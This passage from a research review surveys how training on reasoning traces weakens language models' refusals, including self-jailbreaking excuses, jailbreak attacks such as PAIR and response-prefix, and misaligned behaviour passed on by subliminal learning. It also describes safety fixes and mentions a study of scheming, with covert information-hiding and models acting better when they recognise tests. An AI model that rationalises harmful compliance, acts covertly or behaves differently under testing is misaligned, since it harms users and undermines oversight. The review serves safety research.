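In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-32B solve maths problems with its reasoning switched on, and kept 20,480 examples with correct answers. They made a second version of the dataset by deleting the traces and keeping the step-by-step solutions that followed. They trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on each version and tested both copies on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

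| Training | Attack success rate, % | Responses with excuses, % | AIME 2024, % correct | Quality of ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 6.3 | 14.7 | 0.53 |
| Solutions only | 23.3 | 31.0 | 17.0 | 2.11 |
| Traces and solutions | 53.7 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 1.42 |

The last column is an automatic score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model responds to everyday requests. It helps show whether a base model answers more harmful requests after training only because it has learned to follow requests. The copy trained on solutions alone scored highest on AlpacaEval but answered few more harmful requests than before, so learning to follow requests can't explain the jump to 53.7%. The attack success rate also rose much more with traces than without them in Qwen3-8B-Base and in InternLM2.5-20B-Base, a model from another family.

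Ren and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to habits the student learns from long traces, such as exploring alternatives and backtracking. Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, because the examples with traces are much longer and so expose the student to far more of the teacher's text. Part of the rise may also reflect more competent answers, since only answers with the top harmfulness score of 5 count as successes.

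In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open models and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 3 out of 5. Training on maths problems with reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of 5.27 percentage points. When the models were trained to copy text from the same problems, the rate barely changed (−0.05 points), so exposure to maths problems is not enough to cause the increase.

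In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini edited a set of traces in two ways. One version contained lazy habits, such as seeking confirmation of a first guess, relying on familiar options or following the instructions only in part, and the other left these habits out. The two versions were similar in length, but the lazy traces raised the rate of harmful answers in all eight models, while the more careful ones lowered it in five.

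This suggests that length alone doesn't cause the damage, and that developers might reduce it by choosing better traces. But the results vary a lot between models. Mixtral-8x7B became 29 points more harmful even when trained on the careful traces, and OLMo2-1B did slightly worse after training on the careful traces than on the lazy ones. GPT-4o-mini's edits are also quite different from the long traces that a reasoning model writes for itself.

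### Models that kept their refusals

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, tried to reproduce the effect in models that already had safety training. They used between 10,000 and about 24,000 examples from AM-DeepSeek, a public collection of distilled reasoning traces. They graded only the new models' final answers, not their traces.

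| Starting model | Harmful answers before, % | Harmful answers after, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 10.0 | 20.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 13.3 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, first run | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, second run | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 34.0 | 30.7 |

Harmful answers roughly doubled in the two smaller Qwen models and fell in the other three. Two of those three, Ministral and Gemma, are poor counterexamples because the training damaged them. Ministral's score on AIME 2024 fell from 26% to 3%, and Gemma's fell from 12% to 6%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model is a better counterexample because in both runs it improved at graduate-level science questions without becoming less safe.

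The 7-billion-parameter result is also far milder than Yong and Bach's, although both teams studied the same starting model. One reason is that Zhu and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if it scored at least 3 out of 5. They also used different requests from Yong and Bach, and they trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Using LoRA may have limited the damage. Harmless traces can clearly weaken a model's refusals, but how much depends on the model, the training method and the test.

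### Forgetting or increased compliance

Yong and Bach found that the models could still identify harmful requests. When asked to classify the StrongREJECT prompts, the reasoning models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model identified the request as harmful or illegal in the trace itself. Yong and Bach therefore argue that this kind of damage has a different cause from the traditional explanation, catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier.

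Every StrongREJECT prompt is harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would score 100% on the classification test. Zhu and colleagues also used harmless prompts. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate 300 harmful prompts from 300 harmless ones. It was still about 98% accurate after the reasoning training. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, became no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the model still detects harm but fails to act on it.

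The second result may have a more ordinary explanation. A model that has learned to reason may not have made a decision by the end of the prompt, so a probe that reads the activations there would find none. Refusals also hadn't disappeared, since the two Qwen models still avoided giving a harmful answer to roughly 75% and 80% of the requests.

These findings rule out only the possibility that the model has forgotten which requests are harmful. It could still have lost the habit of refusing them. The compliance score before the trace begins doesn't rule this out either, because forgetting how to refuse would also raise that score.

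Yan and colleagues offer evidence for overwriting. They identified the neurons that were most active when a model refused, and switched them off. Harmful answers rose by 13.3 percentage points, and accuracy on maths problems fell by 18.2. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2.2 points and maths accuracy by 7.3. The two abilities therefore seem to share neurons, and training that improves one could damage the other. To track this during training, the team measured how much the activations of these neurons shrank on harmful requests ($\delta_{\text{safe}}$) and grew on maths problems ($\delta_{\text{math}}$), and combined the two:

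$$\text{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}+\delta_{\text{math}}}$$

This score, the reciprocal activation shift, is high only when both changes are large. Its correlation with the rise in harmful answers averaged 0.65 across four models, compared with 0.23 for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Kini and colleagues used to measure drift. But the new score's correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.89, and the highest, for Qwen3-4B, was calculated from eight checkpoints saved during training.

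Overwriting can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning can make a model less safe without any change to its weights. Yan and colleagues found that 7.6% of Qwen3-32B's answers were harmful with reasoning switched off and 23.1% with it on. Li and colleagues found almost the same ratio on SorryBench, where reasoning multiplied this model's attack success rate by 3.1. But reasoning helped OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which had learned to reason about safety rules, resist the stronger response-prefix attacks.

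The two explanations probably describe different stages of the same failure. Reasoning training weakens the model's tendency to refuse, and a long trace then gives it many chances to find a reason to comply. The second stage can't explain every successful attack, because 40% to 80% of those in Yong and Bach's study involved no self-jailbreaking sentence. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, excuses became five times as common after training on solutions alone, but the attack success rate barely changed.

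### Reinforcement learning without a teacher

Yong and Bach's results suggest that learning from another model's text may not be the only cause. They list two of their nine models as trained with reinforcement learning alone, and both showed the same behaviour. However, according to a footnote, NVIDIA built one of them, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B, from an R1-distilled model. The other, UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL, was trained on about 47,000 maths problems without a teacher's traces. It also made excuses for answering harmful requests, and its attack success rate was in the same 60% to 95% range as the others.

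Self-jailbreaking can therefore occur without trace distillation. A developer who used reinforcement learning on maths problems instead of a teacher's traces could still make the model less safe.

Ren and colleagues suggest that long maths problems teach a model to keep going, try other approaches and work around obstacles, and that when a request is harmful, the obstacle is the model's own refusal. This explanation would apply to both imitation and reinforcement learning on correct answers, since both would reward persistence. It is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

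One model is also weak evidence for how much of the damage each method does. Yong and Bach describe UniReason's starting model only as Qwen3. Alibaba trained at least one ordinary Qwen3 model of similar size, Qwen3-8B, on a larger model's outputs, so UniReason's starting model may have been trained that way too. A better test would be to train the same starting model on the same problems by both methods. Ren and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, but their published comparison covers the models' abilities, not their responses to harmful requests.

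### Limiting the damage during training

If reasoning training damages refusals by moving the weights too far, developers could try to restrict that movement. *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this without adding safety examples.

Slow tuning limits how far the weights can move in each epoch, or pass through the data. After an epoch has taken the weights from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_{i+1}$, the developer measures the size of the change. If it exceeds a limit $\tau$, the developer pulls the weights back along the same line:

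$$\hat{\theta}_{i+1}=\theta_i+\tau\,\frac{\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i}{\lVert\theta_{i+1}-\theta_i\rVert}$$

The student still moves in the direction that the traces suggest, but in smaller steps.

Low-entropy masking instead changes which tokens the student learns from. Entropy measures how uncertain the student is about the next token:

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

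The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the student puts nearly all its probability on one token, the entropy is close to zero. Ma and colleagues excluded the lowest-entropy half of the tokens in each trace from the loss, so that the student would not memorise every word. Where the student confidently predicts the teacher's token, the loss is tiny and removing it changes little. The masking probably matters most where the student confidently predicts a different token, since training on the teacher's token would otherwise do the most to change the student's established behaviour.

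OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the traces, which were short explanations of problems from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The third column is for problems of the kind used in training, and the last gives the average across four other sets of reasoning tests.

| Training | Harmful requests answered, % | Similar problems, % correct | Other reasoning tests, % correct |
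|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.6 | 20.8 |
| Standard distillation | 83.8 | 64.5 | 52.2 |
| Slow tuning only | 45.0 | 40.1 | 57.0 |
| Masking only | 36.3 | 34.9 | 58.6 |
| Both | 31.3 | 36.0 | 57.1 |

Slow tuning and masking each preserved the student's original level of safety or improved on it, and neither hurt performance on the other reasoning tests. However, accuracy on problems like those in the training data fell by more than a third with slow tuning and by almost half with masking. Slow tuning mainly protected the student in the first five epochs. Masking kept it safe for longer, while the student trained without masking became much less safe towards the end.

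With both methods, Llama-3.2-1B and BLOOM-1.1B also ended up within 5 points of their original safety scores, whereas standard distillation lowered those scores by 20 and 26 points. They too lost accuracy on the familiar problems.

It is less clear that the methods work for the reason given. The Llama student's weights moved about 80% as far as under standard distillation, yet it kept most of its safety score. Raising $\tau$ to allow larger changes generally made the Qwen student safer, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

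The safety test had only 80 prompts, so the gap between masking alone and both methods together is only four answers. The starting models also appear to be base versions without refusal training. Before training, BLOOM solved only about 2% of the problems in the other reasoning tests, and many of its "safe" responses may have made little sense, so preserving its safety score would not show that a method preserves refusals.

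Zhu and colleagues started from models that did refuse, and restricted a narrower kind of movement. They computed a direction $\hat{S}_l$ that separates refusals from compliant answers at each layer, then added a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}+\gamma\,\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\left[(h^{\text{new}}_l-h^{\text{old}}_l)\cdot\hat{S}_l\right]^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy loss, $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $M$ is the set of layers where it applies. The activations before and after training are $h^{\text{old}}_l$ and $h^{\text{new}}_l$. The penalty applies to any shift along this direction, but not to changes in other directions.

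The penalty reduced harmful answers from 20.3% to 10.0% in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 25.3% to 11.3% in the 7-billion-parameter one, about the same rates as before training on the traces. Scores on graduate-level science questions were 3 to 4 points lower than with unrestricted training. In the larger model, the penalty worked partly by discouraging the student from writing long traces. The experiment also could not show that the penalty preserves what a student gains from traces, because there was little gain to preserve. Even without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 rose only from 10.4% to 10.8%.

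## Experiments with traces that include safety reasoning

The repairs described so far limit what a student learns from harmless traces. A developer can also add traces in which the teacher thinks through a harmful request and declines it.

### Deliberative alignment

The idea comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to follow written safety policies. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then gave this model requests, each with the relevant part of the policy, and the model wrote a trace that referred to the policy, followed by an answer. Another model with access to the policy scored the results, and OpenAI dropped the poor ones. Next it deleted the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, with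 the same scoring model as the grader.

If $x$ is the request, $s$ the policy, $c$ the trace and $r$ the answer, the fine-tuning step is

$$(c,r)\sim p(\cdot\mid s,x),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\log p_\theta(c,r\mid x)$$

The model writes the trace with access to the policy but is trained to reproduce it without the policy, so it gets a low loss only if it learns the rules that the trace cites. Earlier methods used the policy only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

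In OpenAI's example, a user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. o1 decodes the message, identifies the attempt to trick it, goes through the policy on helping with crime, and refuses. OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests. But the two models differ in much more than this training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement this training caused.

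The method also seems to work on dispositions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training two models to reason about a policy against scheming. Covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have behaved better partly because they had become better at recognising tests.

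In OpenAI's original method, the model learns from its own traces. Two public datasets made it easy to study whether a model can learn safety from another model's traces.

### SafeChain and STAR-1

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, used no written policy. They had R1-Distill-Llama-70B respond five times to each of 50,000 prompts, some harmful and some harmless. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard judged all five responses safe, and then picked one of the five at random, which left 40,000 examples.

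Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on traces that included safety reasoning reduced its rate of unsafe responses to StrongREJECT requests from 63.6% to 46.6%. The model mostly kept its maths and programming scores. Jiang and colleagues also trained a copy on the same prompts with safe GPT-3.5 answers that contained no reasoning traces. That copy gave unsafe responses to only 4.8% of the requests, but its score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

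STAR-1, the dataset from Wang and colleagues, follows OpenAI's method more closely. They started with about 530,000 harmful requests, removed near-duplicates to leave 41,000, and wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm. R1 responded to each request with the relevant policy in its prompt. GPT-4o then scored every response on whether it was safe, applied the right rules and reasoned soundly. Of these responses, 2,368 got full marks on all three, and the researchers selected 1,000 of them, balanced across topics and sources.

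They fine-tuned five of the R1-distilled models on the result. The table gives averages over the same four safety benchmarks they used to compare these models with Instruct models, and over five tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Student | Unsafe before, % | Unsafe after, % | Reasoning before, % | Reasoning after, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 64.2 | 9.7 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 54.6 | 6.7 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
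| Llama 8B | 44.3 | 5.4 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 35.5 | 4.4 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 31.6 | 3.9 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

All five ended up safer than the Instruct models of the same size, and the smallest may have become safer than its teacher. Jiang and colleagues found that R1, without a policy in its prompt, gave unsafe responses to 15.3% of StrongREJECT requests and 37.2% of WildJailbreak requests. After training on STAR-1, the 1.5-billion-parameter student's rates were 6.7% and 15.2%. These figures come from two teams that used the same grader and got similar scores for this student before the extra training, although their scores for some larger students differ a lot. A student could plausibly become safer than its teacher because it learns only from what the teacher wrote with a policy in its prompt, and GPT-4o had already removed the failures.

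The choice of examples mattered far more than their number. The 7-billion-parameter student gave unsafe responses to 32.9% of requests after training on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, and to 29.4% after training on all 40,000. The rate was 16.1% after training on 1,000 STAR examples that GPT-4o had scored lower, and 6.7% after training on the highest-scoring ones.

Wang and colleagues also deleted the traces from STAR-1 and trained students on only the answers. The smallest student then gave unsafe responses to 45.9% of requests, compared with 9.7% when the traces were included. The Llama student's rate rose much less, from 5.4% to 10.5%. Ordinary chat models did better without the traces. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe responses to 2.3% of requests after training on answers alone and 8.6% after training with reasoning. So a student probably learns safety best in the format it already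 uses.

Training on STAR-1, which contains only harmful requests, made the students too cautious. Two of them responded properly to 68.9% of XSTest's harmless questions. Adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78.1%, but also raised the rate of unsafe responses from 6.0% to 9.7%.

### Fifty examples

Training on STAR-1 repairs a model's safety after its reasoning training. Yong and Bach instead mixed safety examples into the reasoning training. They added 50 randomly chosen examples from STAR-1 to the training data for s1.1-7B and trained the model again from the same starting point.

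The new model answered 4.9% of the StrongREJECT requests, down from 80.2%. Its scores on GPQA Diamond and on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, did not fall. The same recipe reduced the share of requests that a Llama-3-8B model answered from 81.7% to 8.1%.

So few examples may have been enough because the starting model could already refuse and only had to keep doing so in its new style of reasoning.

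The protection was weaker against jailbreaks. The model answered 16.8% of the requests when they were reworded in the past tense, 14.6% under a response-prefix attack, and 19.7% of the prompts in WildJailbreak. More examples of the same kind didn't help much. On WildJailbreak, the Llama model answered 24.6% with 50 examples and 21.4% with the full STAR dataset. Yong and Bach conclude that the safety data need to include jailbreaks as well as plain harmful requests. The best method in their comparison, RECAP, which trains models to recover from flawed reasoning, lowered the rate to 11.3%.

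### What remains of the starting model

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested the widest range of teachers and students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They used seven teachers, mostly R1-distilled models, and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. All the students were chat models that already had some safety training. Each teacher was given the policies and wrote traces for the 41,000 requests from which STAR-1 was selected. Llama Guard filtered the traces, and the students were trained on those that remained.

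Bigger teachers wrote safer responses to the training requests, but they didn't reliably produce safer students. Small teachers hurt their students' general performance. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B wrote the traces, the 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests, presumably because it picked up the habits of a much weaker reasoner along with the refusals.

The training did help against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request based on the target's replies. PAIR's success rate fell from 68% to 18% on a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters, but only from 88% to 68% on a Llama student with 1 billion.

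Pathmanathan and Huang then examined the failures by sampling eight responses to each harmful request. For many requests where a single response had been unsafe, most of the eight were safe, so the student had learned to refuse but didn't do so consistently. They also compared the student's token probabilities with those of its starting model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that the two models differed less on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The researchers conclude that the unsafe responses come from the starting model, whose behaviour persists despite the new reasoning. They found the same pattern after further reinforcement learning.

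This suggested a way to choose among responses. For each of the eight responses, the researchers measured how similar the student's activations at the last token were to those of its starting model, then kept the response with the lowest similarity. Compared with taking one response at random, this cut attack success rates by 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, but it also lowered the students' scores on general tests by 8% to 11%. The same method had almost no effect on models with ordinary instruction tuning.

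The evidence for where the unsafe behaviour comes from is only a correlation. Safety reasoning is the main thing the training added, so a response with little of it will look more like the starting model's writing, whatever the cause. Llama Guard was also used to filter the data, reward the students and grade the tests, so any blind spot it has would affect all three. Whatever the explanation, a student can write convincing safety reasoning about a request on one attempt and still answer it on another.

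### Traces the student writes itself

If a teacher's writing style can damage a student, the student could write the safety traces itself. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) put a short instruction before each harmful request, telling the model that the request was harmful and that it should refuse. They let the model respond to harmless requests normally, used Llama Guard to remove unsafe responses, and fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples with the instruction removed.

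Their argument for doing this starts from the distribution $p$ of responses that the student would give to a prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the share of these that pass the safety filter, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of those that pass. For any other distribution $q$ of responses that all pass the filter,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p^{+})$$

The first term is the change the student can't avoid in becoming safe. The second is zero only when the training data match the student's own safe responses, so a teacher with a different style adds to the total. Telling the student to refuse also changes its responses somewhat, and Lee and colleagues can prove an advantage over using a teacher only when that change is small enough. They acknowledge that a small divergence doesn't guarantee a good model.

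In their results below, "safety errors" is the average of four rates: harmful responses on three benchmarks, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions.

| Training data | Qwen3-8B: safety errors, % | Qwen3-8B: reasoning, % | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: safety errors, % | R1-Distill-Llama-8B: reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 76.1 | 39.1 | 67.7 |
| SafeChain | 29.4 | 78.7 | 33.7 | 64.1 |
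| STAR-1 | 15.4 | 78.6 | 13.6 | 64.5 |
| ThinkSafe | 4.5 | 78.4 | 19.1 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the fewest safety errors in six of the seven models tested. The exception was the Llama student, where STAR-1 did better on safety but worse on reasoning.

This comparison is probably unfair to STAR-1. In Lee and colleagues' version, STAR-1 lowered the smallest R1-distilled model's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT only from 82.1% to 77.0%. Wang and colleagues had lowered the same model's rate from 81.8% to 6.7%. The difference probably arose because Wang's team trained all the weights, while Lee's team used LoRA on a small part of the network.

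Training on SafeChain raised Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%, although every example in the dataset had passed a safety filter. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, SafeChain's teacher gave unsafe responses to 44.7% of the same benchmark, so the student may have moved towards its teacher's general behaviour. Another weakness is that SafeChain kept a prompt only if all five of the teacher's responses to it were safe. A prompt that the teacher answers safely half the time would pass that test only 3% of the time, so the dataset mostly contains prompts that the teacher already handled well. When Lee and colleagues applied the same rule to Qwen3-8B's own responses, without the instruction to refuse, the model's safety didn't improve.

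They also had two models of similar size but from different families generate training data for each other. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning after training on data from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This agrees with Pathmanathan and Huang's result for the same small teacher.

ThinkSafe is still off-policy once training begins, because the student imitates a fixed set of old responses. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, made the training on-policy. In their method, OPSA, the student responds to a request without help. A frozen copy of the original model, which has also read a safety instruction $s$, then gives its own probabilities for every token of that response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's:

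$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{frozen}}(\cdot\mid s,x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The loss used in practice averages this divergence with its reverse. For harmless requests, $s$ is an instruction to be helpful. Where the two models agree, the loss is close to zero and the student hardly changes. The models disagreed most in the first ten tokens of a response to a harmful request, where a model usually starts to comply or refuse.

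Fu and colleagues trained all the model weights with each method and used SafeChain's prompts throughout. Their harmfulness figure averages three benchmarks, and their reasoning figure averages five tests of maths, science and programming.

| Model | Harmful, %: before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning, %: before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 | 46.7 | 19.0 | 15.4 | 51.7 | 39.0 | 44.3 | 48.0 |
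| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 | 40.5 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 71.4 | 66.3 | 67.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 34.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 84.0 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 73.3 | 51.1 | 42.0 | 32.3 | 61.2 | 59.8 | 57.6 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.8 | 34.4 | 10.0 | 8.8 | 73.0 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 71.8 |

Most of the safety gain over SafeChain came from having the student generate its own training data. On-policy training added a smaller gain and preserved more of the student's reasoning ability. Some of that smaller gain may have come from the choice of safety instruction. Fu and colleagues searched 30 instructions for the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe responses into safe ones, while ThinkSafe used a simple fixed instruction.

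With OPSA, the response-prefix attack almost never worked. It succeeded 0.4% of the time on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, compared with 8.2% with ThinkSafe. But OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe against PAIR on three of the five models. Attackers can also try many jailbreaks, and for 98.7% of the harmful requests, at least one human-written jailbreak still worked on the Llama student.

Both methods depend on the student already knowing how to refuse. Lee and colleagues warn that base models may not know how, and DeepSeek made most of its students from base models. Yet when Jiang and colleagues forced R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to leave its trace empty, the share of its StrongREJECT responses that were unsafe fell from 63.6% to 0.3%. The student had evidently acquired some ability to refuse, perhaps from the general samples in DeepSeek's data, but its reasoning kept it from doing so.

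### Refusals that made students less safe

Training on safe-looking data can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve three open chat models' refusals across languages. They used LoRA to fine-tune the models on o1-mini's responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. The training data included only o1-mini's final answers, not its reasoning traces.

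On a separate test of 3,150 prompts, jailbreaks worked on o1-mini 3.1% of the time. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% on Qwen3-8B, and repeated runs confirmed both increases. The rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, which could be chance. All three models also scored 4 to 8 points lower on school maths problems.

The researchers blame what they call boundary responses, in which o1-mini stays safe but engages with the subject, for example by discussing a controversial piece of history or playing along with part of a roleplay. An automatic grader classed 33% of the responses as boundary responses and only 57% as simple refusals. Removing the boundary responses reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it, although the maths scores still fell.

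A student model trained only on answers gets no information about why o1-mini engaged with one prompt and refused another, so it might learn only that engaging is often acceptable. Traces could supply the reasons, but this experiment didn't include them. It also had no comparison with fine-tuning on harmless data, and fine-tuning itself could account for part of the increase.

### Traces that waver

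Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, combined 200 harmful questions with 20 jailbreak templates and collected R1's responses. They trained four reasoning models on 1,000 of these responses that a safety classifier had approved, plus 100 harmless examples, but the models remained easy to jailbreak.

The researchers found a pattern in the traces that they call weak vacillation, in which the model firmly rejects the harmful request but hesitates over its framing. For example, it refuses to explain how to make a bomb but considers whether it should still adopt the persona in the jailbreak prompt. These traces contain nothing harmful, so the classifier kept them. Their share doubled after filtering, from 33% to 66%, because the filter removed so many of the other traces.

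To test the effect of wavering traces, the researchers trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on sets of 250 examples. Removing traces with four other faults, such as harmful details, didn't lower the attack success rate. Removing the wavering traces as well lowered it from 45% to 21%.

Filtering this strictly would have left only 6.6% of the data, so they rewrote the prompt for R1 instead. The new prompt told it to refuse harmful requests immediately and not to consider other ways of fulfilling them, even in fiction. They also tried short traces from GPT-4o, traces that run through a fixed list of harm categories, and refusals with an empty trace. These are the averages for the four models:

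| Safety data | PAIR success, % | Harmless questions refused, % | Reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 2.0 | 64.8 |
| R1's ordinary traces | 63.0 | 1.9 | 64.0 |
| R1, told to consider safety | 26.0 | 5.5 | 65.1 |
| R1, also told not to waver | 13.0 | 7.5 | 62.7 |
| Short traces | 13.5 | 6.9 | 63.7 |
| Fixed list of harms | 7.0 | 9.4 | 64.1 |
| Empty trace | 38.5 | 4.8 | 56.0 |

The final prompt corrected several faults at once, so the fall from 63.0% to 13.0% can't be attributed to removing weak vacillation alone. Most of the fall came from telling R1 to think about safety. Even the ordinary traces helped a little compared with no safety training. The attack results are based on only 50 harmful questions.

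The short traces worked about as well as the long ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the long traces contained more discussion of other readings of the request, such as the possibility that the user was just curious. Self-jailbreaking often starts with the same kind of reasoning. Traces that try several approaches help a student model learn maths, but it may learn to refuse better from traces that show the teacher model making a decision.

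### When safety transfers, and who would include it

A student model learns safety from a teacher's traces most reliably when the teacher is given the safety rules, the traces reach a clear decision, and the student can already reason in that style. Choosing traces that pass a safety filter isn't enough, as SafeChain's effect on Qwen3-8B showed. A student that still refuses some harmful requests needs far less data than one that no longer refuses any, and it may learn better from its own traces than from a stronger model's. Even under good conditions, the trained student resists plain harmful requests much better than it resists an attacker who keeps trying.

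Training on traces that include safety reasoning takes little compute. Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter student on STAR-1 in 45 minutes with eight GPUs. They released the dataset for non-commercial research only, but a company could follow the same method with its own policies. Yong and Bach urge developers of open reasoning models to include safety examples routinely, since many train only for ability.

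Developers have different incentives to include safety data. A company that sells access to a model under its own name is held responsible for the model's output, so it has a clear reason to include safety data. A developer who publishes a small student to show off its maths scores gains little from including it, and doing so may lower those scores slightly or annoy users with needless refusals. Someone who secretly collects another company's traces will mostly request mathematics, science and code, because those are the abilities worth copying. They would have to get safety examples elsewhere, and a person who wants the student for harmful purposes has a strong reason to leave them out.

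## Experiments with an unsafe teacher and filtered data

A teacher can also have a bad habit, such as deleting files when nobody asked it to. A cautious developer might have the teacher work only on tasks unrelated to the habit, then discard any example that still shows it. In many experiments, the student still picked up the habit from the remaining examples.

### Subliminal learning

Alex Cloud and colleagues first described this effect, known as subliminal learning, in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every response that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The student then named owls as its favourite animal more often. The team also used misaligned teachers, which give harmful or deceptive answers to ordinary questions. *Examining the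 Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that students inherited the misalignment from numbers, computer code and reasoning traces.

Cloud's team worked mainly with OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment on three open models. They trained each student on 10,000 number sequences and compared it with a control trained on sequences from the same model without the teacher's preference. The effect was strongest in Qwen2.5-7B. After training on numbers from a teacher told to admire Donald Trump, the student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, while the control named him in 0.06%. The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. Chess moves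 also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

Training sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers told to love those animals. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested refusals instead of favourite animals. They weakened the refusals of two chat models by subtracting a refusal direction from their activations, at several strengths. They then fine-tuned the original models on the weakened models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. Control students learned from the unweakened models' answers to the same prompts. The table shows attack success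 rates on 100 harmful requests.

| Strength of weakening | Llama-2 teacher, % | Llama-2 student, % | Qwen2.5 teacher, % | Qwen2.5 student, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| 0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

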